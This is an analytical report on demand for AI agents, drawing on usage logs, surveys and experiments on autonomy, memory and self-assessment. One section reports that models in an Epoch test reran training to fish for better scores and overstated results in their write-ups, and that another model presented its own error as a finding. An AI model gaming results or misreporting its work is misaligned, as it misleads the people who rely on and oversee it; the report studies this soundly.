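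The March edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), used a sample from one week in February 2026 and reported that collaborative use on Claude.ai had increased slightly again. Delegation fell sharply in the API data, even though coding was moving to more automated workflows there. The fall may partly reflect a change in the mix of products rather than in how people work, because Claude Code accounted for a growing share of API traffic and splits a job into many small requests, which the index labels as separate tasks.

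Claude.ai users who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely to delegate than newer users. They gave fewer directive instructions and did more back-and-forth work. In Claude Code, more experienced users used auto-approval more. These findings are compatible, because a programmer can let Claude edit files without approving each edit and still discuss the result with it repeatedly. The findings also come from different groups of people, and neither study followed those who had stopped using the product.

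In the most recent edition, from June 2026, Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling and added new classifications, which makes comparisons with earlier editions difficult. Continuous sampling should reduce problems like the effect of students' holidays on the February sample.

The June report is more useful for comparing products. A model rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than conversations in the chatbot and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About a third of the gap arose because people used Claude Code to make different things, and the rest because they delegated more of the work on the same tasks. For blog posts, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session had a single human instruction.

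The gap was still 0.26 points when both sides used Claude Sonnet, so differences between models were not the main reason for it. Either Claude Code's design encourages people to hand over more, or people who already want to hand over a task choose Claude Code. Either way, a company can sell one model to people who want different amounts of control.

Users were more involved when the work was more valuable. In conversations about the tasks of higher-paid occupations, they took 1.53 times as many turns as in those about lower-paid occupations, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn. These customers also paid for more computing.

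### OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's data give a different impression, partly because they count text as well as people. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied the use of Codex, which does office work as well as coding, in the first half of 2026. Most of the authors work for OpenAI or are its paid contractors. They compared personal accounts, business accounts and OpenAI's own staff:

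| | Personal accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of the text produced by Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Outside OpenAI, chatbots still have far more users than agents, but agents now produce more text in businesses. The business figures imply that a typical Codex user gets about 10 times as much text from Codex as the average user gets from ChatGPT. Much of the Codex text consists of commands and intermediate steps that nobody reads, so the volume of text is a better measure of computing than of value. It does show that a company charging by usage would get its revenue mainly from a minority of very heavy users.

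People are also giving Codex larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of personal Codex users who made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) cautions that these estimates are "directional rather than exact".

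The measure also rises if people use Codex more. If one request in a hundred is for an eight-hour job, a user who makes two requests a month has about a 2% chance of making at least one, while a user who makes 30 has about a 26% chance. Requests per user are unlikely to have risen fifteenfold in five months, but a smaller increase could explain part of the change. Long requests are also compatible with Claude Code's 45-second median turn, because a user who makes one very long request a month may make hundreds of short ones.

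Johnston and colleagues present OpenAI's staff as a preview of what happens when people face few barriers to using agents. On 11 June 2026, Codex worked for a total of 2.5 hours for the median employee who used it. At the 99th percentile, employees had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, which is possible only with several agents running at once. But OpenAI trained its employees to use Codex, and they have no usage limits and don't pay for it, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what customers would buy.

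Similar growth at Anthropic has run into a limit on how much agent output employees have time to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August agents' interactive working hours outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

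The theory of directed technical change predicts attention-saving inventions like these tools when the elasticity of substitution is low. Better self-monitoring would be another such invention.

Other businesses are far behind. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares the 10% of its business customers that produce the most text per user with customers near the middle. The top group produced 2.6 times as much as the middle group in January 2026 and 8.3 times as much by June. The report also highlights a 108-fold increase since February in the number of legal workers using Codex each week, but the starting point was low. Johnston and colleagues report that in June, at the outside organisations for which they had job titles, Codex produced only 1.9% of the average legal user's text.

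More people who aren't programmers are using agents, but much of the work is still technical. OpenAI's *Codex for knowledge work* reports that knowledge workers other than developers make up about 20% of Codex users, and that their number is growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. In *Enterprise signals*, coding and the operation of software systems and agents made up nearly 75% of messages to agents, while writing was the most common use among messages to ChatGPT.

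### What the AI Agent Index records

Usage logs show how people use products, but not how much autonomy each product allows. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 agents available at the end of 2025, using public information, and grades their autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user directs the work, at level 3 the agent consults the user, at level 4 the user only approves, and at level 5 the user only watches.

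| Kind of agent | Number in the index | Usual autonomy level |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business agents | 13 | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 in use |

When a company sets up a business agent, its staff choose the triggers, actions and limits in advance. The agent may then run without anyone approving its steps, though the company still controls what it is for. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval by default when a customer sets up an agent, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it.

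Browser agents have the most freedom while they work. Users can't easily redirect Perplexity's Comet, for example, until it finishes the task they gave it. But four of the agents in the index still ask for approval before high-risk steps such as payments.

The index can't show whether agents outsell tools, because Staufer and colleagues included only systems that were already fairly autonomous. For example, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls in a row without help and handle broad instructions. They relied on public documents and did not test the products. They graded the most capable version of an agent when customers could configure it in several ways. A high grade therefore describes what a company offers, which may be more than customers use.

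### Work that starts without a request

Some customers already use agents that keep working after the user leaves. In the autonomy study, Claude rated each group of similar API actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Routine checks of computer systems' health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Watching an inbox and alerting staff to urgent messages scored 7.5 and 1.7. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 and 2.2, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether any of the trades were real.

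The March edition of the Economic Index found that two kinds of automated work at least doubled their share of API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. One was sales work, such as researching possible customers and drafting emails to them. The other was monitoring markets or investments and proposing trades. Staufer and colleagues describe business agents that start work when an email arrives or a database changes.

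Most of these are monitoring jobs, where unprompted action is most valuable, and the customer still sets the goal. Trading for profit comes closest to open-ended agency, because almost any trade could serve the goal. Software can also measure trading results in money, which is unusual among these jobs.

### How far sellers' data can be trusted

Nearly all these logs belong to companies that sell agents. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), outside researchers can either rely on the companies' own analyses, which often answer the companies' questions, or use public datasets that contain more casual use. Anthropic has let three outside groups design studies of its data, but its staff collected the data.

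Anthropic and OpenAI benefit from showing rapid growth, and Anthropic also benefits from showing that people remain in control. But a 45-second median turn and a Codex share of under 1% among personal users do little to promote autonomous agents, so there is less reason to suspect that the companies exaggerated those figures.

Johnston and colleagues cite some evidence from outside these two companies. In SWE-chat, a dataset of real coding sessions from open-source developers, users often correct agents. In a study of a browser agent from Perplexity, an AI search company, people used the agent for shopping, travel, learning and careers as well as work. That range is much wider than in the logs of coding agents, since the product a company sells influences which demand it can observe.

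Business surveys give very different figures for AI use because they measure different things. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from June and July 2025 in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. In early August 2025, the US Census Bureau's survey of American businesses found that only 9.7% had recently used AI of any kind to produce goods or services. The Census figure gives equal weight to every business, and most are small, while McKinsey's includes organisations where only one team is experimenting. The Census figure is better evidence of how many firms use AI in their operations, though it doesn't separate agents from tools.

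Even accurate usage logs can give a wrong idea of what people value. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of 207,049 research sessions, in which data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions. But the scientists Anthropic surveyed thought coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results. People may use AI mostly where it already works well, and might pay more for help it can't yet give.

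### Memory in the records

Usage studies contain much less about memory than about autonomy. Staufer and colleagues recorded memory as one of each agent's technical features, but their main findings don't include how many agents have it or what it stores. The Anthropic and OpenAI studies don't compare otherwise similar users with and without memory.

The best available evidence concerns skills, which are reusable instructions for a particular kind of work. A team might write a skill for laying out its monthly report, and Codex can then follow it in every later session. The share of Codex users who used at least one skill in a week rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. Among OpenAI's business customers, 19% of users at the firms that used AI most used a skill, compared with 3% at typical firms.

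Some of these skills, such as image generation, come installed with Codex and have little to do with memory. But Johnston and colleagues found that much of the growth came from skills that users or their organisations had written, and that businesses used these more than individuals did. This suggests demand for memory about how to do the work. Users keep this memory in files they can read, edit and share, so it doesn't have to belong to any one agent.

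OpenAI lists "persistence" among the things an agent needs, but by this it means features that keep an agent working until a task is done. None of these studies measures whether customers want an agent with a lasting record of its own abilities. A skill can serve some of the same purpose. An engineer can add a warning about a mistake Codex keeps making, and every agent that loads the skill will receive it.

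## What builders, workers and customers say they want

Usage logs show what people do with products that companies already sell. Surveys can also cover products that don't exist yet and work that people would rather keep doing themselves. But respondents don't have to pay for what they say they want, so someone who asks for privacy or control may not be willing to buy it. Answers also depend on who responds, since a manager who buys an agent and an employee who has to work with it have different things to gain and lose.

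### Why builders keep agents on short runs

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Its main figures cover 86 systems that organisations were already using or piloting. In 68% of these systems, the agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five.

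Only 60 builders answered the question about steps, so the margin of error on the 68% would be about 12 percentage points even in a random sample. The researchers recruited respondents mainly through professional networks and events on AI agents. Some agents may also stop early because their task is short.

In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, the team had fixed the agent's workflow in advance. One AI insurance agent always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It works out how to do each step but can't change the objective. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment where software checked the agent's changes before they went live.

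Builders limited their agents mainly because they doubted the agents' reliability. Several teams had no good set of test cases, and several found that errors increased as tasks became more complex. The insurance team might learn of a mistake only after it lost money or a patient's approval was delayed.

Frequent stops for review make sense when agents often make mistakes. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a reviewer finds every error and has the agent redo every step since the previous review. With a single review at the end, the agent needs about 273 steps on average to finish correctly, because any error means starting again. With a review every 10 steps, it needs about 111. At 99.9% per step, the figures are about 111 and 101, so the extra reviews save only about 10 steps. Builders who limit agents to 10 steps today may drop the limit when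 agents become more reliable.

These builders had little reason to remove people for the sake of speed. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background. For much office work, this weakens Gwern's argument about human delay. His argument about cost still applies, since 72% of builders wanted to reduce the hours people spend on tasks, and every review adds to those hours.

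Builders also wanted self-monitoring, but they didn't always put it inside the agent. Some teams had a second model score its confidence in each answer and send doubtful cases to an expert. Another team kept old models running alongside new ones because upgrades could break its agent. That team needed consistent behaviour, which didn't require giving the agent a lasting description of itself.

The limits partly reflect what models could do in 2025. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested models on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop. Even the best model available in December 2025 failed about 40% of them. GPT-5, for example, did not recognise that a refund request for a delivered parcel was a return. At the prices in the budget example, an agent that fails this often loses money unless somebody checks its work. Models have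 improved a lot since then, so more recent surveys are a better guide to what builders want now.

### Has the picture changed since 2025?

AI agents have become much more common at work. SecurityBrief US's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026) reports on a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, of 1,100 developers and other technology professionals. In April 2026, 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier, and daily use rose from 14% to 37%. The earlier figures come from Stack Overflow's larger annual survey, so part of the increase could reflect differences in who answered.

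Organisations also planned to give agents harder work. In Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026*, 57% of surveyed organisations used agents for multi-stage work, and 81% planned more complex uses in 2026. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of more than 1,300 professionals, 57% had agents in production, and 32% named quality as a top barrier. Both companies profit when businesses build agents, so their adoption figures deserve more caution than LangChain's figure on quality.

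Nylas' *The State of Agentic AI in 2026* reports that only 4% of teams let agents act without any human approval. Digital IT News' *2026 State of AI Development Report by OutSystems* reports that 52% of organisations now let agents run with less direct oversight while people keep supervisory control. These figures could both be right, because a company can let an agent search its files freely and still require approval before the agent sends an email.

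*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that many now supervise agents in ways other than reviewing each step. Of those surveyed, 52.3% check the result after the agent has finished, 50.5% set limits before it starts, and 30.8% review changes step by step. A quarter said their attention to permissions was limited or had declined. Some agents may therefore gain freedom because their users have stopped looking closely, without anyone deciding to trust them more.

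None of these surveys repeated the question about the number of steps, so the 68% figure may be out of date. Newer evidence suggests builders are accepting longer runs but gives little sign that they want agents to choose their own goals.

Engineers do show some interest in AI that takes initiative. The software company Atlassian reports in *How AI is changing developer workflows* that they wanted a "proactive observer" next. Most said they might later trust an agent to coordinate work on its own, in narrow contexts and with strong guardrails. An observer can point out a problem without permission to fix it, much as OpenAI's dots can gather information more freely than they can act. Atlassian also found that teams got more from AI when their documents were current and easy to find. For these teams, useful memory is largely shared records about the work.

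### The tasks workers would hand over

Builders choose what an agent may do, but other people often have to work with it. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. They rated tasks from their own jobs, 844 in all, from 1 to 5 by how much they would want an AI system to do the whole task. Before answering, the workers considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared losing their job.

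The average rating was above the midpoint of 3 for 46.1% of tasks. Only 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6% averaged 2 or less. Workers who were open to automating a task most often said it would free their time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3, and some workers wanted help with their workflow but not with creating content.

Shao and colleagues also measured how much human involvement workers preferred, on a scale from H1, where AI does the task alone, to H5, where it needs a person throughout. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. On 47.5% of tasks, workers chose more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

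This result is hard to interpret because the question asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which depends on what AI can do as well as what workers want. An accountant who wants to stop reconciling invoices might still choose H4 because she expects the AI to make mistakes. In interviews, 28% of workers expressed fears or other negative views about AI, most commonly that it was inaccurate or unreliable. Workers with that concern may want less involvement as AI improves, but a designer who wants creative control probably won't.

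Some workers described an AI with a particular role, such as checking laboratory data and flagging problems with samples. Such a role could last for years, and the AI might need to remember past work to do it well. But the worker or employer would define the role, so these answers show demand for bounded agents rather than AI with its own goals.

### Does investment follow workers' wishes?

Shao and colleagues compared workers' wishes with investment by using a language model to match companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator to the tasks in their survey. They found that 41% of the matches were to tasks that workers had little desire to automate, and they call this a critical mismatch.

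The figure is less striking given how many such tasks there are. On average, workers rated automation positively for 46.1% of tasks and were neutral or negative about the other 53.9%. If the study used the same cutoff when comparing tasks with start-ups, the less wanted tasks received somewhat less than their proportional share of matches. Shao and colleagues also found no significant difference between wanted and unwanted tasks in the average number of companies per task. Start-ups therefore seem to largely ignore workers' wishes rather than work against them.

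Most of the matched tasks were in software development and business analysis. Founders know the work in these fields and customers already buy software for it, so the fields may be profitable whatever workers think. The comparison also counts companies rather than the money invested in them, and one large developer may spend more on agents than hundreds of start-ups.

### What customers would pay for privacy

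Consumers usually choose an assistant for themselves, so researchers can ask them directly what they would pay for. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which each person made six choices between two imaginary plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price and in three privacy features, which the researchers varied independently so that they could estimate the effect of each feature in dollars. If a feature puts people off as much as a $5 price increase, they would pay $5 to avoid it.

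| Feature | Monthly amount people would pay to avoid it |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers read conversations | $11.20 |
| Answers contain sponsored content | $6.46 |
| The company trains its model on conversations | $2.97 |

The model adds these values, so avoiding all three would be worth $20.63 a month. That is more than the $20 OpenAI charges for a whole Plus subscription, which suggests people might pay less in a real purchase than they did in the experiment. The ranking is probably more reliable than the amounts, since a tendency to spend imaginary money freely would raise all three.

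The experiment did not vary memory, initiative or personality, so it can't show what those are worth. An assistant that remembers its user's health and finances stores more information that a human reviewer could read. The experiment suggests that a company could make memory more attractive by promising that no employee will read this information, and customers could value that promise more than a promise not to train on it.

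### The protests over GPT-4o

The best-known evidence that customers care about an AI's personality is the protest over OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to it. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

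*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that users described GPT-4o as a companion and its successors as "cold" and "robotic". It treats the protests as grief over a lost attachment, not as a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found practical reliance as well as attachment in 1,482 English-language posts from August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. One person who ran a creative business called losing the model without notice a huge blow.

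Some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. Posts that described losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights. OpenAI might therefore have faced much less protest if it had offered the old model alongside the new one, even if few people kept using the old one.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, classified them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, these shares gave each of the following reasons:

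| Reason | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalised help, memory or shared history | 11.4% |

Each post could have up to two reasons. Wu has so far checked the classification of reasons on a sample of 200 posts, where the models and one human researcher agreed fairly well on the main categories. Users mentioned shared history less often, but memory may still have mattered to them, since most posts that mentioned shared history also mentioned trust or a continuing relationship.

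These users wanted a form of stable identity. Lai quotes one who had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Changing the model changed how the chatbot talked, even though it did not erase ChatGPT's stored notes about the user, which belong to the account. This is a problem for companies that build an agent's identity from notes and settings so that they can change the model. The method may work for an accounting assistant but fail for a companion whose customers notice changes in tone.

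A person can want a companion with a stable personality without wanting it to have goals or do anything between conversations. The protesters' demands fit this distinction. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, 42% for access to GPT-4o and 20% for users to have more control over which model they used. None of Wu's named categories of demand was about letting GPT-4o start work unprompted or choose its own aims. The nearest, rights and welfare, at 12%, included the ethical treatment of both AI and its users.

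These users wanted GPT-4o to keep behaving in a familiar way, which a model with fixed weights can do without keeping an accurate record of its own abilities.

### How many people wanted GPT-4o back?

The protesters were a small and vocal group. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, which posted about 10 times each on average, and those Lai studied came from only 381. When OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement, it said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

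If ChatGPT had 100 million daily users, 0.1% would be 100,000 people. If they each paid $20 a month, OpenAI would have risked at most $2 million a month in revenue, and it would have saved the cost of maintaining an old model.

The 0.1% figure probably understates the demand, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers. If 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Paying users also had to select it instead of the default, and from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations. Some people who had valued GPT-4o for such conversations may have stopped using it before February.

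OpenAI said that feedback from these customers had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. An adjustable personality is cheaper to maintain than a separate model for every group of loyal users. It may satisfy people who liked GPT-4o's style, but it is less likely to satisfy someone who believed that Rui existed only in GPT-4o.

OpenAI also had a reason not to give some users the attachment they wanted. Wu notes that it presented lower levels of unhealthy emotional reliance on GPT-5 as an improvement over GPT-4o. A company can therefore see demand for attachment and still decide not to sell it because of the harm to users or to its own reputation.

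### When the buyer is not the user

At work, an employer often chooses the agent and its permissions. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 50% of senior executives use agents every day, compared with 40% of developers, and that executives' support is influencing companies' choice of technology. An executive who is enthusiastic about using an agent for her own work may not have to correct the errors it makes in other people's work.

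Suppose an agent could save an analyst either two hours a week by matching invoices, which she dislikes doing, or five hours by writing budget commentary, which she enjoys. She would want the agent to take the invoices. If her employer values her time at $75 an hour, it gains $10,800 more over 48 working weeks by automating the commentary instead. If replacing her would cost $40,000, her employer has a financial reason to follow her wishes only if losing the commentary would make her at least 27 percentage points more likely to leave that year.

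Workers' preferences therefore matter most when the workers are hard to replace, or when an agent works badly without their cooperation. An analyst who resents an agent may check its work carelessly or stop giving it information it needs. The agent may then save her employer less than expected.

Workers can also want to give an agent more autonomy than their employer would. A programmer who approves dozens of harmless commands a day would save time by switching approvals off, as experienced users of Claude Code often do, but her employer would bear most of the consequences if the agent deleted a customer's data. A survey of only workers or only executives would miss this difference.

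Consumers choose and pay for their own assistants, but only from the products companies offer. A subscriber who preferred GPT-4o could cancel ChatGPT, but she could not take the model to another company. Cancelling would have shown OpenAI that she was unhappy but would not have brought GPT-4o back, so her continued subscription was weak evidence that she liked the replacement. Only about 2% of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another service.

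## Experiments on memory, self-monitoring and stable identity

A business will keep paying for an agent's memory only if it makes the work better or cheaper. Researchers can test whether it does by giving two copies of an agent the same jobs and letting only one keep notes. Self-monitoring and stable identity are harder to test this way.

### Agents with and without memory

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents on customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In one session, for example, a customer agrees to a partial refund but asks the agent to wait. In a later session the agent has to pay the refund, and the agreed amount is recorded only in the agent's memory.

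Agents without memory failed every task of this kind, while agents with memory succeeded 55% to 100% of the time when they needed a single fact that hadn't changed. Agents without memory failed because Mishra and Mishra designed the tasks so that the answer was available only from memory. In an ordinary office, the answer would probably also be in the customer's file, so memory would add less.

When a fact changed between sessions, such as a customer's address, mainly the agents that relied on searching past sessions had trouble. The table shows results for GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, across the three kinds of work. The costs are for the simplest support tasks, where a session without memory cost 0.046 cents.

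| What the agent can consult | Success on changed facts | Cost per session |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts of earlier sessions | 95% to 100% | 0.126 cents |
| A summary rewritten after each session | 70% to 100% | 0.095 cents |
| A list of facts that overwrites old values | 75% to 100% | 0.066 cents |
| The list of facts plus a search of past sessions | 50% to 80% | 0.111 cents |
| A search of past sessions | 35% to 70% | 0.073 cents |

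A search can return both the old address and the new one without indicating which is current. Adding a search to the list of facts therefore made the agent less accurate. Even when the search returned the latest value, the agent acted on it in only 30 of 55 cases. A smaller check with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern.

Memory added less than a tenth of a cent to each session, so wrong actions matter far more to a buyer than computing costs. If remembering an address saves a shop $1 of staff time, and each failure costs it $10 by sending a parcel to the wrong place, the memory has to be right 91% of the time to pay for itself. In customer support, the list of facts was right 95% of the time, which would earn the shop 45 cents per parcel, while the search was right 70% of the time, which would lose the shop $2.30 per parcel.

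Full transcripts are accurate, but the agent has to reread a longer history each time. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) found that, in most tests, models recalled more from the whole history than from a store of extracted facts. The store became cheaper after about ten interactions, which an always-on assistant could reach within days.

Memory can also help an agent avoid large losses. *LiveMACE* (2026) compared five agents that had memory with matched versions that didn't, in changing markets. With memory, all five had smaller losses in their worst cases, and four also had shorter losing streaks and smaller falls from their peak. An investor would pay for that, although smaller losses don't guarantee higher profits. The agent running on Google's Gemini stored the most but scored lowest for applying what it had stored.

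### Learning from past work

Most of these memories concern the customer or the job, but an agent can also keep a memory of its own experience. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of memory as a separate category. Such a memory could serve as a practical self-model.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested what an agent should keep from its past work. Their agents practised household tasks, online shopping and science experiments in simulations, then attempted tasks they had not seen. The underlying models did not change. Averaging the results for three models on the three kinds of task gives:

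| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons drawn from past attempts | 49.0% |
| Records of past attempts and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Records, with new lessons for a task when useful | 59.9% |

Agents that kept both lessons and records did worse than those that kept records alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that a mistaken lesson can lead to more lessons with the same mistake. For example, an agent that wrongly concluded that cups are never in drawers would stop opening drawers, so its later records would show no cups there and its next lessons would repeat the mistake. Deleting the original lesson would not correct those records.

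The most successful of the memory designs that Wang and colleagues compared also had the lowest average cost. It keeps the records, writes guidance for the current task if past results suggest it will help, and then throws the guidance away. An old mistake in the records can still influence the agent, but the agent no longer treats it as a rule.

Agents with stored lessons can perform worse than agents with no memory. With Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the three models, an agent using ExpeL, an earlier method that stores general rules, solved 7% of household tasks, compared with 29% for an agent without memory. With a stronger model, the same method raised success from 70% to 88%. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which a model repeatedly condensed its own memory. Its performance improved at first, then fell below that of an agent with no memory.

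Agents also struggle to learn from practice. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from the research group Epoch AI, tests this with an obscure board game, chosen because models are unlikely to have memorised it in training. In July 2026 Epoch AI found that three leading models did not improve over 30 playthroughs, although it had encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. They scored far below an expert's 20 points out of 21. By October the newer GPT-6 Astra got perfect scores in more than half its attempts, but Epoch AI attributed these to one overpowered card and banned the card. Finding it was useful, but the perfect scores alone don't show that Astra learned from one playthrough to the next.

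Keeping a record of its own reasoning can help an agent perform much better within a single job. In one version of the ARC reasoning test, the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions too. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that when researchers kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The model probably no longer had to work out its plan again at each move.

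These results favour logs over written self-descriptions. A note that an agent is bad at database changes may no longer be true after the developer replaces the underlying model. If the agent keeps dated records of its attempts, it can work out its current weaknesses when a job requires it. Customers would then get most of the benefit of a self-model without the agent maintaining a fixed account of itself.

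### Do models know when they are wrong?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train AI. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. Epoch compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Allowing for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

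Both models reported more success than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points even when the method does nothing. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

The models' working transcripts show that both had recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model with higher scores. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. In any case, better error detection would not have been enough to prevent the inflated results, because the models had already noticed the problem, so a buyer also needs the agent to disclose its errors.

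In other cases the model seems not to have understood its mistake. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models work that Epoch's staff normally do. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest on average, each meeting 65% of the requirements for a human employee's work.

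A November update included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

Epoch's tests are small and reflect the standards of one research organisation. The October version had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually succeeds at it on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. When an agent is reliable enough, a buyer can delegate to it without relying on its self-assessment.

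Models also tend to favour their own work. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that the bias remains after researchers allow for differences in quality. A company that let a model choose between its own draft and an employee's could therefore reject the better one. Researchers disagree about the cause, which may be that a model's own text is more familiar to it or that it writes in the style it rates most highly. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater ability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse.

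Models can catch some of their own errors. Nature Portfolio (2026), in an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, describes a Princeton test in which a system based on Claude Opus 4.8 received the research questions from two unpublished papers. The system noticed its own fabrications and did not exploit loopholes in the scoring. But it settled on hypotheses too early and reviewed its own work too leniently. The papers' original authors scored its attempts 1 and 2 out of 6. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that two papers make a small sample and that such evaluations leave researchers much discretion.

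When an agent overstates its results, customers spend more on checking them. Suppose an agent tries 20 research ideas, two of which work, and a researcher's check of each idea costs $1,000. The firm spends $2,000 if the agent reports only the two successes, but $20,000 if it claims that all 20 worked. Honest and accurate self-assessment would therefore save the firm $18,000, even though the agent's ideas are the same in both cases.

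That saving gives developers a reason to improve self-assessment, and they have begun to advertise something similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says customers can delegate with more confidence because the model understands their intentions better and restrains its own behaviour. But demand for honest self-assessment depends on customers discovering mistakes. Epoch's experts could tell that the claims were inflated. A customer who can't check may prefer the agent with the most impressive report, at least until something goes wrong. Demand will probably be strongest where errors come to light quickly or the buyer has expert staff.

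### A continuation, a fork and a stranger

An agent can assess its work without a settled view of what it is. Perrault and Wilder (2026) argue in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that developers still have clear incentives to train more durable dispositions about selfhood and cooperation. Agents that act more independently will have to deal with others whose goals only partly match their own, and an agent whose behaviour changes greatly with context is poorly suited to that work. They add that a stronger sense of self may be useful in agents meant to be persistent "employees".

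Their experiment shows how far current models are from having such dispositions. A model reads that it is one of many instances on a platform, each with its own credit balance. Instances earn credits by doing tasks and pay 10 credits a round for computing. If an instance's balance falls below zero, the platform shuts it down and deletes its context, the text it has been working with.

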